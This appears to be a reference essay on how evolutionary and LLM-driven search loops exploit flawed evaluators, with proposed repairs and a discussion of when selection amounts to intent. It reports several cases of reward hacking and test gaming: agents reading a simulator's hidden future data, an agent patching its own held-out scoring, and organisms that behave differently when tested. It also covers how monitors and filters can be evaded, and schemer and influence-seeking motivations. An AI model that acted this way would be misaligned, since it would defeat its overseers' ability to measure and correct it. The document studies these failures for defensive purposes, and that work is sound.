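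Unchecked properties are common outside search loops too. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a command-line terminal. They found 323 tasks (16%) that at least one of three leading models could pass without solving. The models were told to look for shortcuts but could not read the scoring code. The figure therefore measures how many tasks allow an exploit, not how often an agent would use one unprompted. It probably underestimates how many tasks a search loop could exploit, because a loop can make thousands of attempts at a single task.

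Whether an exploit was accidental matters more for choosing a repair than for judging the score. NIST, the US standards institute, considers a measurement invalid whenever a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. An exact token count rejects a violation whether it was accidental or deliberate. Hiding the scoring code, by contrast, should mainly help against models that would read and exploit it. It does little to prevent accidental exploits, which seem to be frequent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a project that used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The paper lists noise and unintentional reward hacking as two common problems with the project's evaluators.

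Flaws in code are usually easier to repair than flaws in a model judge, because one line can require a schedule to include all 300 transactions, while code can't require an explanation to be better. Instead of adding a check in code, ACES and Rainbow Teaming changed what they asked their models to do, and both still relied on a model's judgment afterwards.

Exploits also differ in how far they spread through the archive. If only the winner is an exploit, a user can discard it and take the runner-up. That would not have helped in the worst transaction-scheduling run, where the top 69 programs shared one exploit. In such cases, users need a copy of the archive saved before the exploit appeared, so that they can restart from it.

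### Checking outputs more exactly

Exact checks have the clearest measured effects. Restoring the token limit lowered the two cache policies' scores by 27 and 69 points, and requiring all 300 transactions removed almost all of AdaEvolve's fivefold lead over independent sampling. These figures measure how much false score the repairs removed from known exploits. Neither team reports rerunning the loop many times under the repaired evaluator, which would be necessary to measure how often it then finds a different exploit.

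A mathematical bound can sometimes expose an exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports runs on the 26-circle problem in which the highest raw score exceeded ten billion. In a legal packing, the circles' total area, which is π times the sum of their squared radii, is at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of the radii is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. The sum of the radii is therefore at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues excluded every score above 3 when they reported these runs. This rule can never reject a legal packing, but it would miss an exploit that scored 2.7, even though the best known packings reach only about 2.636.

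The designer of an evaluator must also choose what score to give a candidate that fails a check. In its guidance for AlphaEvolve users, Google Cloud recommends a score such as −10,000 for programs that fail basic safety and validity tests. For constraints on the solution, it prefers partial credit, because a program that passes four tests out of five is closer to correct than one that passes none, and the search can build on it.

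Giving invalid candidates partial credit can reward them for breaking constraints. If the objective is the score minus w times the size of the violation, this happens whenever the gain in score exceeds the penalty. Google Cloud warns of this and advises a much larger w. But no fixed penalty is large enough when an exploit can raise the score without limit. An exploit that scores ten billion still ranks first after a penalty of 100,000. A safer rule gives invalid candidates between 0 and 1 according to how many checks they pass, and gives every valid candidate more than 1. The search can still move towards validity, but no invalid candidate can outrank a valid one.

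### Restricting edits and access

Google's guidance also tells users to confirm that the code outside the editable block has not changed. This check would have stopped one of the two cache failures, in which the model edited selection code outside the block, but not the other, where the faulty line was inside it. The evidence for limiting the size of edits is weaker. Cheng and colleagues saw more exploits with full rewrites than with small edits, but gave no rates.

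Google also recommends keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the model cannot see. The best direct evidence for hiding the evaluator comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which reports that exploits occurred more often when the agents could read the detection functions, but gives no rates. Zhong and colleagues report that, on one kernel task, none of 49 attackers without the scoring code found a particular exploit, while attackers who could read the code found it twice. The paper does not say how many attackers had the code, so this result shows only that access can help.

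Hiding answers has larger measured effects. Removing the old results and the file tools cut the pass rates of Wahi's agents by 11 to 65 points. NIST cites a Scale AI test in which blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%.

The information can also leak from a simulator. *RoboPhD* (2026) describes a search for policies that finish a computing job on time at the lowest cost, using cheap cloud machines that may become unavailable at any moment. One agent read the full record of future availability from the simulator's internal state and so planned with perfect foresight. The developers redesigned the interface to remove that access. This is better than telling the agent not to look, because the policy can no longer read the record.

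A less obvious gap appears in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. The final agent from that search included a patch for one task's held-out scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The paper presents the patch as a repair, and it seems to be one, but an agent's code should not have been able to change its own held-out scoring. Selection would also have favoured a dishonest patch that raised the score.

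### Held-out validation

Google Cloud advises users to test winning candidates on held-out data after the experiment. It gives no figures on how often this catches an exploit or on the effect of its other recommendations. It also recommends fixed random seeds, which make scores repeatable but give every candidate the same cases to adapt to, so the final held-out check becomes more important.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the hidden tests exposed the program that looked up its answers instead of compiling, but they did not stop the search from discarding the real compiler. A user who had saved both programs could have recovered the better one.

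*AIChilles* (2026) goes beyond a fixed set of extra cases by searching the range of valid workloads for those on which an evolved systems program does worse than the human-written program it started from. It found hidden weaknesses in several evolved programs. Such a weakness may be an ordinary bug rather than an exploit, but either is worth knowing about before deployment.

A hidden test is held out only if the search loop does not use its result. In the self-improvement experiment, each agent worked from public scores, while the outer loop used private scores to decide which version of the agent to keep, accepting seven of 99 proposed rewrites. Agents could not tune their work directly to the private score, but the outer loop still optimized it, so the winner's score may be partly luck. Four benchmarks that played no part in selection provide stronger evidence. On these, the final agent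 matched or beat one that people had developed over two years.

### A second model that inspects candidates

Ishibashi and colleagues built a reviewer into Vesper, their system for evolving programs. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a separate agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper does not use candidates flagged as exploits as parents for new programs.

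Without such a bar, one exploit could take over much of the search. Vesper keeps separate populations of at most five programs and draws a parent from the top fifth 70% of the time, so an exploit ranked first would be the parent of 70% of new programs in its population.

The experiments gave every configuration the same budget of 40 million tokens and ran each one twice. In half of them, the proposer could also search a database of earlier attempts.

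| Proposer | Database | Share flagged | Best valid score with reviewer | Best valid score without reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The last column leaves out scores above 3. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the reviewer improved results for the stronger model, but these figures do not support that. The best valid score was never higher with the reviewer, and a simple cap on the reported score did at least as well. The cap did not remove exploits during the search, so they could still become parents, yet the runs without a reviewer reached 2.63599. Perhaps those runs found their best packings before the exploits appeared, or valid programs survived in other populations.

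One drawback of the reviewer is that it uses part of the budget, which leaves less for producing programs. In runs without the database, the stronger model produced 338 programs with the reviewer and 452 without the reviewer. The weaker model produced 101 and 110, a difference too small to explain much of its lower scores with the reviewer. Those lower scores may be due to chance, since each configuration was run only twice.

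The flags suggest that the stronger model wrote more exploits, and the raw scores support this, since the weaker model never scored above 3 even without a reviewer. But two models on one problem are weak evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that more capable models need more checking. Nobody measured how many exploits the reviewer missed or how many legitimate programs it flagged. A reviewer is also unusually easy to replace in circle packing, because a few lines of code can check the geometry. The case for a reviewer is stronger on problems where no such check exists, but Vesper has no published results on those problems.

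Other uses of a second opinion have had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues had a model review its own search after each new best score. This lowered the measured hacking rate by about 19 points on GPU kernels but raised it by about 21 points on ALE-Bench. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* gives no rates for AlphaEvolve's critique agent.

### When a repair becomes a new target

The main objection to all these repairs is that a check used in selection becomes part of the evaluator. The loop then optimizes against both the old score and the check, so it will favour any candidate that scores well through a flaw and passes the check when it should fail.

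A reviewer with a good detection rate can still fail in this way. If it catches 90% of exploits, its errors are independent, and a run produces 50 exploits, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Real errors are rarely independent. If the reviewer consistently misses one kind of exploit, candidates that use it pass review every time, become parents and spread it to later candidates. Selection alone can cause this, even if the proposer has no information about the reviewer.

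Feedback can speed this up. When the Teacher, the reviewing model in Wahi's prompt optimizer, rejects an edit, the Optimizer gets up to three attempts to revise it, with the earlier objections in its context. Wahi acknowledges that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only suit this Teacher better. Limiting the attempts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Fixed rules have a related weakness. One of Wahi's gates searches for known phrases that tell an agent to open files or run commands, so an edit that asks for the same thing in unfamiliar words would pass.

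The objection does not apply equally to every repair. A check becomes a useful target only if its result affects selection or feedback and it makes mistakes on candidates that the proposer can reach and that also score well. A check that makes no mistakes about a property cannot reward a candidate for faking it. If the evaluator counts the transactions itself, a candidate cannot pass off three as 300. This holds only when the evaluator uses its own data. A check that calls the candidate's own code to get the length of a list is precise but easy to fool, and the flawed evaluator for Cloudcast calculated costs correctly from a false description of the network.

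Exact checks also leave other properties unchecked. A load balancer must now place every expert, but it might still exploit an error in the simulator. Each added check removes one way to get a false score, and the loop then selects for any that remain.

In Zhong and colleagues' work on hardening benchmarks, one repair went wrong under optimization. One model attacked a benchmark's scoring code, another patched it, and a solver had to confirm that honest work could still pass. On KernelBench, the patches cut the success rate of attacks based on publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%. But to save computing time, the team had replaced the solver with a single reference solution, which did not submit its kernel in the standard way. The patching loop was therefore optimizing against an evaluator with an unchecked flaw, and its final patches accepted the reference solution but rejected every honest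 kernel in the test. After an extra step relaxed two of the rules, the scoring code accepted 98% of one model's honest attempts and 92% of another's, and still blocked all the attacks.

On 77 terminal tasks, the team used a real solver throughout. The attack success rate fell only from 50% to 39% with known exploits, but from 39% to 17% without hints. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%, as stricter scoring began to reject valid solutions that differed from the ones the loop had tested.

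The search can't optimize against a held-out test if the results don't affect which candidates it keeps. But the test can still share a flaw with the main evaluator. Wahi's fixed preamble would pass a held-out test scored by the same judge, and a second set of random inputs would not expose a kernel that reads leftover memory. A held-out test works best when it measures quality by a different method, such as timing a whole network instead of one kernel.

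A held-out test also protects less if people act on its results. AlphaEvolve's users typically found a loophole, changed the evaluator and started again. If a failed held-out test prompts the restart, the user's changes carry information from that test into the next search. One or two restarts reveal little, but after dozens the test becomes a slow form of feedback. A team that expects to restart often should therefore keep some test cases unused until the final run.

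## When selection begins to resemble intent

It is hard to tell from an exploit alone whether some part of the search loop was aiming at the flaw in the evaluator, but the answer affects which repairs will work. Selection can produce what looks like deception in systems that have no goals and no knowledge of the test.

### Organisms that stopped when tested

Digital organisms are short programs that copy themselves inside a computer, with occasional random errors. The computer runs an organism faster if it performs certain computing tasks, so it replicates sooner and leaves more descendants. Around 2001, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to hold a population's replication rate constant while studying how it coped with harmful mutations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers, describes the experiment.

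Each time a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady at first but then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared dead in the test even though they replicated faster than their ancestors elsewhere.

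Random variation and a filter are enough to explain this. Suppose that 10,000 mutants replicate faster than their parents, and that one of them happens to stop copying itself when it receives the test inputs. The test deletes the other 9,999 and passes that one. Its exact copies carry no new mutation, so they never face the test, and their speed lets them take over the population. None of the organisms needs any information about Ofria or the purpose of the test.

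Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. Replication rates still rose, because organisms now performed the rewarding tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task with probability p passes the test with probability 1 − p, by not performing the task there, and later gains the extra speed a fraction p of the time. The product of these two numbers, p(1 − p), is greatest at p = 1/2, since an organism that always performs the task fails the test and one that never performs it gains no extra speed.

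Ofria's final repair, which worked, was to track replication rates along each lineage and delete any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The system no longer relied on a separate test, so organisms gained nothing by behaving differently in one.

The same collection includes an exploit that looks like sabotage. Researchers were evolving repairs for faulty software and scored each program by how closely its output matched a set of target files. One program deleted the target files when it ran, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and all its rivals. A developer who found this in code written by a language model would probably suspect intent, but here an evolutionary algorithm made the edits.

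### A circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, here one that repeats 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but Layzell's search had only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. It scored real circuits rather than simulated ones.

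Networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so to get the search started, Layzell had to reward the strength of the output even if it was only noise. The rest of the score rewarded a steady frequency near the target, measured from 20 samples over two milliseconds. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to produce a good score. Nobody had programmed the search to use radio waves, and a simulation would have left them out. Even the real oscillators depended on their surroundings, and some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring workbench.

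The radio circuit is an ordinary exploit, like AlphaEvolve's functions that went negative between test points. Ofria's organisms look more sinister because they behaved differently when tested. The difference comes from the evaluators. Layzell's evaluator rewarded any strong signal, while Ofria's deleted every organism whose speed it could detect, leaving those whose speed it missed.

### Selection, prediction and control

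The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes two ways something can become good at achieving an outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome can guide its behaviour, as when a hacker breaks into a secure system. Or selection can preserve whatever behaviour achieves the outcome, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. The essay argues that people tend to see intent in both.

The distinction helps us predict what happens in a new situation. A system guided by predictions can find another route to its goal, while a product of selection tends to repeat what worked before. The radio circuit amplified signals from nearby computers, so away from them it would have nothing to amplify. An engineer who wanted to fool the same evaluator there could bring a transmitter to supply the signal.

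The distinction between selection and prediction is less useful for search loops because they combine both. The loop selects among candidates, but the language model that proposes them can predict the effect of an edit. Evidence that selection spread an exploit therefore does not rule out that the model predicted the exploit's effect when proposing it. The essay accepts that such mixtures are common. In the comments, one reader doubts that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, counts as selection, since it has no pool of competing candidates. Another suggests that prediction is itself a kind of selection among hypotheses.

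*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes selection processes from controllers. A selection process can try any option, score it and try again, and only the final choice matters. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every step matters. A search loop is a selection process, while an agent that opens files and runs commands within one task is a controller. An exploit can arise in either, so the distinction helps locate its source.

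Demski also explains why a search comes to need something like a controller. If evaluating an option takes almost no time or compute, a search can try everything. As evaluations take more, the search has to be more selective about what to try next. FunSearch could draw a million samples and discard nearly all of them. A loop that uses hours of agent time on every candidate needs a proposer that predicts what will score well, and such a proposer may also predict flaws in the evaluator.

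Nobody has drawn a precise line between selection and control, as Demski acknowledges. Natural selection is plainly a form of selection, but each life in it has real consequences, as each of a controller's actions does. A chess program resembles a controller in playing one game at a time, but it selects each move by searching through many possible ones. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system. Even a precise line would not settle whether a system has intent, because a thermostat is a controller and few people would say that it intends anything.

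### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a more permissive standard. We take the intentional stance towards a system when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. In Dennett's view, a system we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. The best argument for this is that we judge one another the same way, without inspecting anyone's brain. For a language model, this standard would not depend on whether the model's written reasoning is honest.

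Whether a search process seems to have intent depends on what we count as the system. Someone who assumed that Ofria's organisms wanted to avoid detection would have correctly predicted that they would get around the first patch. That prediction holds for the population over many generations, but no individual organism got around the patch. An organism that stopped only for the old inputs would have replicated at full speed in the patched test, and the system would have deleted it. Similarly, a developer may be right to expect a search loop to get around the next check but wrong to conclude that any single model call is trying to.

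Dennett also wrote of "competence without comprehension", the ability to do something well without understanding it, as when termites build a mound without a plan. One reader of *Optimisation* uses the phrase for what the essay calls selective optimization. The phrase fits the organisms and the radio circuit, but it fits language models less neatly because a model can often explain a flaw when asked. Being able to explain the flaw does not prove that the model was thinking of it when it wrote the exploit.

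### Deception with and without intent

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, so the definition needs an account of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that researchers can test from behaviour. Under this account, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

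In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and he knows the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to receive it anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Other versions of the definition cover people who act for several reasons at once and outcomes that an agent intends only in some circumstances.

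*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the idea to a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It earns 2 points if the opponent does not attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak defender, and in practice attacks whenever the defender retreats.

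| Weak defender's move | If the opponent attacks after a retreat | If the opponent never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |
| Defend | 2 | 2 |

A weak defender therefore defends to prevent an attack, since it would retreat if it were certain that none would come. The opponent holds back as if it had seen that the defender was strong. Sahbane and colleagues count this as a false belief that the defender is strong. The defender does not share that belief, so it has deceived the opponent.

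This approach suggests an experiment to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate exploit. In OpenEvolve's search for cache policies, the model deleted five characters and the program then kept every token. Researchers could take the prompt from just before that edit and run it thousands of times in two versions, one unchanged and one stating that every working program will receive the top score. If the deletion is equally common in both, the model was probably not making it to raise the score, but if it is much rarer under the guarantee, that is evidence of intent. Because the guarantee might also make the model edit less, researchers should compare the deletion's share of all edits.

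The definition is hard to apply here because it is unclear what counts as the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The search loop fits this description because a different evaluator would lead it to keep different programs, whereas a finished cache policy does not adapt to the evaluator. If every program were guaranteed the top score, selection would no longer favour the exploit, so by this reasoning the loop "intended" the high score. Ofria's population would pass the same test. This probably stretches the definition too far, since Ward and colleagues formalise it only for an agent that makes a single decision.

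Biologists who study animal signals define deception by its effects. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapt this approach to AI in *AI Deception*, where they call a signal deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the sender, the response is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's. In an earlier survey with the same title, Park and colleagues (2023) similarly ask whether a system regularly behaves in ways that create false beliefs, and whether we would call the same behaviour deceptive in a person.

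The best argument for a functional definition is that a false signal can do the same harm whatever produced it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes another experiment, in which small robots evolved to find food and avoid poison. In some runs, robots came to treat blue light as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to shine blue light near the poison. The light misdirected robots that followed it, and an observer can establish this without deciding whether the robots had intentions.

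The definition's last condition refers to what the sender believes, so the definition relies on mental states more than Chen and colleagues suggest. Ofria's organisms had no obvious beliefs, so it is unclear whether they meet this condition. Search loops raise a second problem. To separate strategic falsehoods from lucky errors, Chen and colleagues look for three signs: the signal becomes more likely as its reward increases, it recurs reliably, and it changes what the receiver does.

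After selection, a lucky error can show all three signs. In the worst run of the transaction-scheduling experiment, for example, the highest-ranked programs all skipped most of the transactions. After such a run, the exploit looks like a stable strategy even if it began as an error. To tell the difference, researchers would have to measure how often the proposer wrote the exploit before any selection.

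Chen and colleagues also allow an evaluation system to be the receiver. On that reading, nearly every exploit in a search loop, even an accidental one, could count as deception. This is a workable use of the word, but we then can't infer from "the system deceived its evaluator" what any call was trying to do.

### Pooled knowledge in companies

Courts have faced a similar problem with companies. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The court accepted that a jury could combine what different employees knew, so if one employee knew the reporting rule and another knew about the withdrawals, the jury could treat the bank as knowing both.

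A search loop can divide knowledge in the same way. This may have happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114, where one model proposed changes and another wrote the code. Critics of the legal doctrine object that pooled knowledge does not amount to a purpose, since two people who each know half of something have not decided to act on it. The objection is at least as strong for separate model calls, which may never share any reasoning. The analogy works better for responsibility, because a company that designs the evaluator and runs the loop can be answerable for a foreseeable exploit that no call intended.

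### Five tests

The following tests are this reference's own synthesis of these positions, and nobody has validated them as a set.

1. Does the exploit vanish without selection?
2. Does any call represent the flaw?
3. After a patch, does the loop find the next exploit faster than it found the first?
4. Does the skill carry over to a new evaluator?
5. Does the system hide the exploit from observers who do not affect the score?

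To find out whether an exploit depends on selection, researchers can make the same number of calls from the starting prompt without building on the winners. If the exploit is just as common, the proposer produces it without selection. If it never appears in 8,000 independent calls, the proposer's rate is very likely below about 1 in 2,700. A low rate doesn't show whether the loop assembled the exploit through blind steps or a later call recognized the flaw after seeing earlier scores.

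We can distinguish selection from intent by checking whether the model represented the evaluator's flaw during any of its calls. The evidence may be a statement in the model's reasoning, a comment in its code or a pattern in its internal activity. For example, an agent that copied cached answers wrote that it would output the exact string it had found. If the model never mentions the flaw, that is weaker evidence that it was unaware of it, because its written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. The experiment with a guaranteed top score would help because it does not depend on what the model writes.

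A search loop that has learned something about how its evaluator fails should find the next flaw sooner after the first is patched, so researchers can test for learning by comparing the two search times. A single comparison is very weak evidence, because if both exploits are equally likely to turn up on each call, the second will be found faster half the time by chance. The probability of that happening by chance in all of five independent runs is 1/32, or about 3%. The flaws also have to be about equally hard to exploit, and the surviving candidates may already contain most of the next exploit. Researchers could control for both problems by running the search against the patched evaluator twice, once with the old archive and once from scratch.

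*Optimisation* predicts that the products of selection will generalize poorly. Researchers could test this by giving a new task, whose evaluator has a different kind of flaw, to both an evolved agent and the agent the loop started from. If the evolved agent exploits the new flaw more often, it has acquired a general skill or habit. That need not be intent, since a habit of hard-coding expected outputs would also transfer to many tasks.

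The strongest sign of intent would be a candidate hiding an exploit from observers who have no influence on its score. Selection could not explain this, because it can favour concealment only from observers whose verdict affects which candidates survive. Ofria's organisms stopped replicating in the test that could delete them, but Ofria could still see the population's replication rate rising. With language models, the explanation may be harmless, because they write tidy, reassuring comments by habit. Researchers would need to compare the comments a model writes on exploits with those it writes on honest edits.

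### The tests applied to two cases

Ofria's organisms are a useful baseline because nobody thinks they intended anything. In the cache policy case, a language model wrote the exploit.

| Test | Ofria's organisms | OpenEvolve's cache policies |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishes without selection? | almost certainly, but the account describes no control run | unknown |
| Does a call represent the flaw? | no calls to examine | no reasoning recorded in the longest run |
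| Next exploit faster after a patch? | a second exploit appeared, but the account gives no times | unknown; the same slip returned in a later experiment |
| Carries over to a new evaluator? | not tested | not tested |
| Hidden from outside observers? | no | no sign of it |

The organisms are probably a clear case of selection without intent, although only the answer about hiding rests on direct observation. A tendency to stop when given the test's particular inputs would bring no benefit if there were no test. We lack data on how many generations each exploit took to appear and on how the organisms would behave under a different kind of test. Even if the second exploit had appeared in fewer generations than the first, that would not have shown intent, because the population might have kept useful pieces of code from the first.

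The cache policies look like a similar case. The faulty programs returned every token openly, and the researchers found the exploit by counting the tokens the programs kept. The same mistake appeared again in a new experiment with a different editable block, so it probably recurred because it is easy to make.

Three more kinds of data would make the case for an accident much stronger. The first is how often the model drops those five characters when no score is at stake. The second is the exact prompt before each faulty edit, which would show whether the model had seen a similar program with a very high score. The third is repeated runs under the repaired evaluator, to measure whether and how quickly another exploit appears. The researchers could collect all three with the same software.

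### How selection can lead to intent

Dharna and colleagues argue that modern models have not removed the old failures of evolutionary search and can make them worse. Several common features of search loops could turn an exploit that was found by accident and kept by selection into an intended one.

Including scores in the prompt is the most direct way for search to lead to deliberate exploits. Suppose a model call receives two cache policies that are identical except for the five missing characters, with scores of 27.0 and 95.6. A capable model can infer that the evaluator does not check how many tokens a policy keeps. Once it has, leaving the characters out again is a choice, so the next exploit could be deliberate even though selection produced the example.

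Some loops keep notes on what worked. A note such as "returning more items raises the score" would remain even if every program that did so were deleted, so after a patch, the proposer would start with a hint about where the evaluator had been weak. This effect may be small, since Vaid's fresh agents cheated only slightly more often on a new problem with an earlier agent's notes than without them.

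Selection can also favour agents that plan. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Evan Hubinger calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible plans or actions according to some objective. The criterion such a model uses to choose among plans becomes "an objective of sorts". This criterion can differ from the loop's score, and the agent can pursue it in situations the loop never tested.

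A comment on *Optimisation* suggests that if the environment varies so much that no fixed behaviour works everywhere, selection may most easily find a system that makes its own predictions. A benchmark with hundreds of different tasks is such an environment. A fixed trick that fools one evaluator would help little there, but an agent that first works out how each task will be scored could gain on many of them. Varied benchmarks therefore protect against narrow exploits but might favour a general ability to find exploits. This is still a conjecture, and reward hacking fell in the one self-improvement experiment that measured it on a different task.

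### Selection of motivations

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends this reasoning to what an AI system wants. It observes that training, which changes a model's weights, favours any motivation that leads to well-rewarded behaviour. A model might seek reward for its own sake, or it might seek influence, meaning that it wants its own tendencies to survive into the deployed system. A third kind of model, often called a schemer, has some other long-term goal and tries to survive training in order to pursue it. All three can behave identically while their work earns high reward.

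Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to distinguish reward-seekers, which care only about present reward, from models that seek influence. Developers truthfully offer the model full control of its own reward inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker should accept, while an influence-seeker should decline because accepting could lead the developers to retrain or discard it. If developers keep training until no model accepts, they may end up with an influence-seeker, or with a reward-seeker that no longer believes the offer.

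This is the same process that defeated Ofria's first two tests. A filter that removes what it detects shifts the population towards what it misses, without anyone planning it. The organisms show that the mechanism works, but not that current models have such motivations. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that these motivations will arise and treats its categories as idealized. It classes fixed habits, such as hard-coding the answer to a faulty test, as ordinary reward hacking, and suspects that they are less dangerous, partly because they depend more on familiar circumstances.

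Most search loops don't change the model's weights, so selection can act only on text and code, but it can still produce something like a motivation. An instruction such as "before starting, find out how this work will be graded" could spread through a population of self-editing agents because it raises scores on many tasks. It would then steer each agent much as a goal does, regardless of why it was written. Anyone could read the instruction, unlike a motivation stored in weights.

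In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich respond to AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. They find the claim unconvincing as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. A search loop resembles plant breeding more than life in the wild, since the user decides what counts as success. A candidate that resisted deletion would gain nothing unless resistance raised its score or disabled the selection step. Selection for a score is therefore a good reason to expect exploits of that score, but a much weaker reason to expect a general drive to survive.

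### Oversight of calls and lineages

Many proposals for overseeing AI rely on a monitor that reads what a model does and looks for bad intent. In a search loop, such a monitor can miss an exploit that the model never intended. Even a perfect monitor, one that flagged every call in which the model meant to cheat, would flag nothing if the missing five characters were a slip each time, and the faulty program would still rise to the top of the archive. It would also flag nothing in a pipeline that runs 20 honest experiments and reports only the best one.

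Overseers therefore also need to examine what the loop keeps. They can look for sudden jumps in the best score and compare the programs before and after each jump. In the long cache experiment, a reviewer who traced the lineage across the jump to a full-cache score could have found the edit that removed the token limit. Ofria also compared organisms with their ancestors in his successful repair. An exploit that builds up through many small gains produces no jump, so the reviewer should also compare the winning program with the starting program on properties the score does not measure.

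Reading individual calls is still worthwhile, because some exploits begin with a stated plan. But if the loop drops every flagged candidate, selection favours exploits with no visible intent. Chen and colleagues describe the same danger in training, where monitoring can encourage deception aimed at the monitor.

A team can reduce this risk by using only exact checks to reject invalid candidates during the run. A monitor also reads the calls, but its findings stay outside the loop until the run ends. Exploits that only the monitor catches will then stay in the archive longer and use up part of the budget. However, the team needs a monitor with no influence on selection to test whether the system hides its exploits.
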